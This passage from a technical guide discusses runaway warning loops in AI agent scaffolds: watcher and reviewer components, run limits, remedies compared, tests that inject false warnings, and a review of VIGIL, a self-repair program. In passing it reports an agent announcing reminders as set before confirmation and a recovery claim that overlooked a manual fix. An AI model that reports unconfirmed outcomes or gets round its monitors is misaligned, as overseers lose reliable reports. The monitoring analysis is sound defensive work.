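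### Review by a reader with a fresh context

A model that hasn't read the earlier warnings may judge the next one better. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors across 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts) and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. The table shows how the results depended on what else the model could read.

| What the reviewer could read | Errors found | Findings that were correct | F1 |
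|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The full original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The full session and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but it did not clearly beat a single review there. The comparison with the second review is also imperfect, because the reviews were in different languages. Still, a watcher that rereads its own warnings is in much the same position as that second reviewer, so a fresh context may help it.

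Even the best reviewer missed nearly three quarters of the errors, and more than two thirds of its findings were false. If the scaffold logged every finding as a warning, the reviewer would add false warnings to the loop. It would be safer to let the reviewer confirm or reject existing warnings but not add any.

The reviewer's context is fresh only if the scaffold leaves out the state note and the earlier warnings. To judge line 6, the reviewer would receive the billing results from 10:01, 10:02 and 10:09 and say whether they show a current fault. It wouldn't know that a similar brief timeout came before last month's outage, so it might reject a warning that a better-informed reader would keep. Song tested error-finding in finished work, so its results are only indirect evidence about judging old warnings.

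### Limits on turns, retries and spending

A limit can end a run without changing anything the run has stored. The billing system would never reach a turn limit, because each run ends after three short calls. A daily spending limit might stop it at 11:05, just after the watcher has written 64 warnings. If someone restarted it at 11:10, the watcher would read all 64 and continue. The agent built by Lawton and colleagues has a limit on its planning cycles, but its beliefs carry over to the next cycle and its plans carry over to later sessions. After a limit stops a run, someone should move the warnings to where the components can't read them and measure the condition again before restarting.

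Amazon's Lambda service limits how many runs can occur in one chain of events. Lambda runs short programs in response to events, such as a new message in a queue, so a program that writes to the queue that triggers it can restart itself forever. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that supported services attach a count to each event, and the program passes on the updated count when it writes the event to another service. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the owner.

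An agent's scaffold could attach a count to each warning, one higher than the count on the warning it came from, and refuse to store any warning whose count is above a set limit. Unlike a turn limit, this would work across scheduled runs. But every step has to pass the count on. Amazon's Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through Amazon's DynamoDB database, because the count is lost there. A summariser would also lose the count unless the scaffold copied it.

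A limit on the length of a chain can also still allow a large number of warnings. With a gain of 2, one warning could produce 131,070 others if the maximum is 16 steps, or 14 if it is three.

Blocked text needs to be stored where it can't restart the loop. When Lambda blocks a run, the queue keeps retrying the message and may eventually move it to a dead-letter queue, which holds messages that a program couldn't process. AWS warns that if this second queue also triggers the program, another loop begins. The same would happen if a scaffold moved blocked warnings to a file the watcher reads. AWS also tells developers to fix the code that writes back to its own trigger, since the limit only contains the damage.

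### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Link it acts on | Result in the billing example | What still gets through | Real warning it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip own warnings | Warnings → watcher | Gain falls from 2 to 1 | Warnings repeated in the planner's reasons | A fault in the watcher |
| Count each source once | Log and note → all readers | One precaution for line 1 | Copies with missing sources | Independent reports from one source |
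| Read only observations | Log → watcher | No warning at 10:15 | Timeouts caused by precautions | A fault visible only in the planner's reasoning |
| Cooldown of an hour | Watcher → log | Old warnings disappear before it ends | Warnings in longer-lived stores | A second billing fault within the hour |
| Merge duplicates | Watcher → log | One warning per cycle | Rising severity | A second fault merged with the first |
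| Measure again | Watcher → log | The accepted batch prevents a repeat | Timeouts caused by precautions | An intermittent fault |
| Fresh reviewer | Watcher → log | Lines 6 and 7 can be rejected | False approvals | A fault recognisable only from history |
| Turn, retry or spending limit | The run as a whole | Usually none | All stored warnings | Any fault while the agent is stopped |

### When the fault is real

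A system that discounts repeated warnings can miss a real, persistent fault. If the four reports that raised the planner's estimate from 10% to 90% had come from four separate timeouts with independent causes of error, 90% would have been correct. A planner that merged the reports into one would have stopped at 25% and might have done nothing.

A precaution can also remove the evidence of a fault. Suppose the billing service really is down and the planner suspends all calls to it. The billing client then records no more failures, so a watcher that reads only observations has nothing to report. The planner may treat the lack of new reports as a sign of recovery. The scaffold should keep the fault open until a check succeeds, and alert a person if it stays open too long.

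The crudest remedy is to hide every warning. In *Rancher-logging-fluentd too much log in stdout*, Fluentd's warnings had almost filled a user's disk, possibly because Fluentd was reading its own logs. The user turned off all warnings with the option -qq but noted that this wasn't a long-term solution. The option would also have hidden warnings about any other fault.

Suppressing repeated warnings is worthwhile only if the delays it prevents cost more than the faults it hides, so a low share of true warnings isn't enough reason to suppress them all. Suppose that out of 100 repeated warnings, 95 are echoes that each cause $2 of needless delay, and 5 report a real fault that costs $100 if missed. Suppressing all 100 would save $190 and lose $500. If a missed fault cost $20 instead, the loss would be $100 and suppression would be worthwhile.

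### Choosing which link to cut

The developer can choose a link from the map in four steps.

1. For each link in the reinforcing loop, note whether it carries new observations or only text derived from old ones.
2. Keep any link that is the only route from an observation to the component or person who must act on it. Also keep any link that a useful balancing loop needs.
3. From the remaining links, cut the one that lies on the most reinforcing loops. If two are equal, prefer the one that code can cut without relying on a model.
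4. Estimate the remaining gain. If it is still close to 1 or above it, cut another link.

In the billing system, this rule means cutting the watcher's access to warnings and reasons. Both text loops that multiply warnings use that link, and it carries no new information from the billing service. The watcher keeps its route to the planner, which needs to know about real faults. One reinforcing loop remains, in which smaller batches mean more calls and possibly more timeouts. The planner could limit it by restoring the normal batch size after a set number of successful batches.

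A test then has to show that the loop has gone and hasn't moved to another store.

1. In a test copy, inject a false warning with an invented detail, as in the earlier tests. Run the system for longer than any store keeps a warning in view, and include a restart and a compaction.
2. Search every store for the detail, including reworded versions. The calligraphy business found its journal in a second file after emptying the first.
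3. Repeat the injection and count the warnings that descend from it. If there are none after *n* injections, the gain is probably below 3/*n*, so 30 clean injections suggest a gain below 0.1. (This is the 95% upper limit if the number of descendants follows a Poisson distribution.)
4. Make the simulated billing service fail for an hour, first on every call and then on a fifth of them. Check that a warning reaches the right reader in time, and that the warnings and precautions end after the service recovers.

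The developer should repeat the test whenever someone renames a component or adds a store or type of input, because those are the changes that exposed Red Hat to its loops.

### VIGIL, which turns logs into diagnoses

*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a program that reads another agent's log, diagnoses faults, and proposes changes to that agent's instructions and code. Fixed rules assign each event an emotion and an intensity from 0 to 1, so a long delay might become frustration at 0.9. Frustration or anxiety of at least 0.4 counts as a "thorn", a fault to repair.

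The changes affect what the agent does, and its actions produce the next log. This loop is balancing if a change repairs the fault, but it can become reinforcing if a change causes more failures. In Cruz's test, VIGIL proposed an instruction to retry failed calls once and code that also retries calls. If the agent and the code each retried once, one request could become four calls to a service that was already failing some calls.

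VIGIL uses some of the remedies above. It stores its diagnoses separately and leaves the agent's log unchanged, so a person can check a diagnosis against the events. It also rewrites one marked section of the agent's instructions instead of adding to it, so old advice doesn't pile up.

VIGIL's merging rule is riskier. If the same emotion and cause recur within five minutes, the rule raises the intensity of the earlier entry, up to a cap. Cruz doesn't describe any check that the second entry reports a new event, or any record of which events VIGIL has already processed, so two runs over the same 24-hour window might count one failure twice.

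VIGIL can also miss real faults. An entry's intensity halves every 12 hours, so it falls from 0.9 to below 0.4 in about 14 hours. If VIGIL applies its threshold to the reduced value, a thorn will disappear in that time even if the tool is still broken and the agent has merely stopped using it. VIGIL also discards most entries below 0.25, so it could overlook a minor fault no matter how often it recurs.

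When VIGIL's own diagnostic tool failed, VIGIL recorded the failure as a thorn and labelled it internal. The label helps, but a separate store like Fluentd's would be safer, because advice about VIGIL's bug could otherwise end up in the other agent's instructions.

A person currently starts each VIGIL run, which limits how fast the loop can repeat. Cruz suggests that VIGIL could start automatically after several frustration events in a short time. A developer should estimate the loop's gain before making that change, because each failure caused by a bad repair could then trigger another repair.

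The published test used a synthetic reminder agent and a log of 12 events. At first, the agent announced every reminder as set before it had confirmation. After the changes to its instructions and code, it never did, and the average delay fell from 97 seconds to 8. Cruz says VIGIL's diagnostic tool recovered without outside intervention, but someone had corrected that tool by hand. The test shows that VIGIL can help repair a real fault, but it doesn't cover false ones. To test for a loop, a developer could add one false failure to the log, run VIGIL several times, and see whether the thorn fades or its advice produces new failures.
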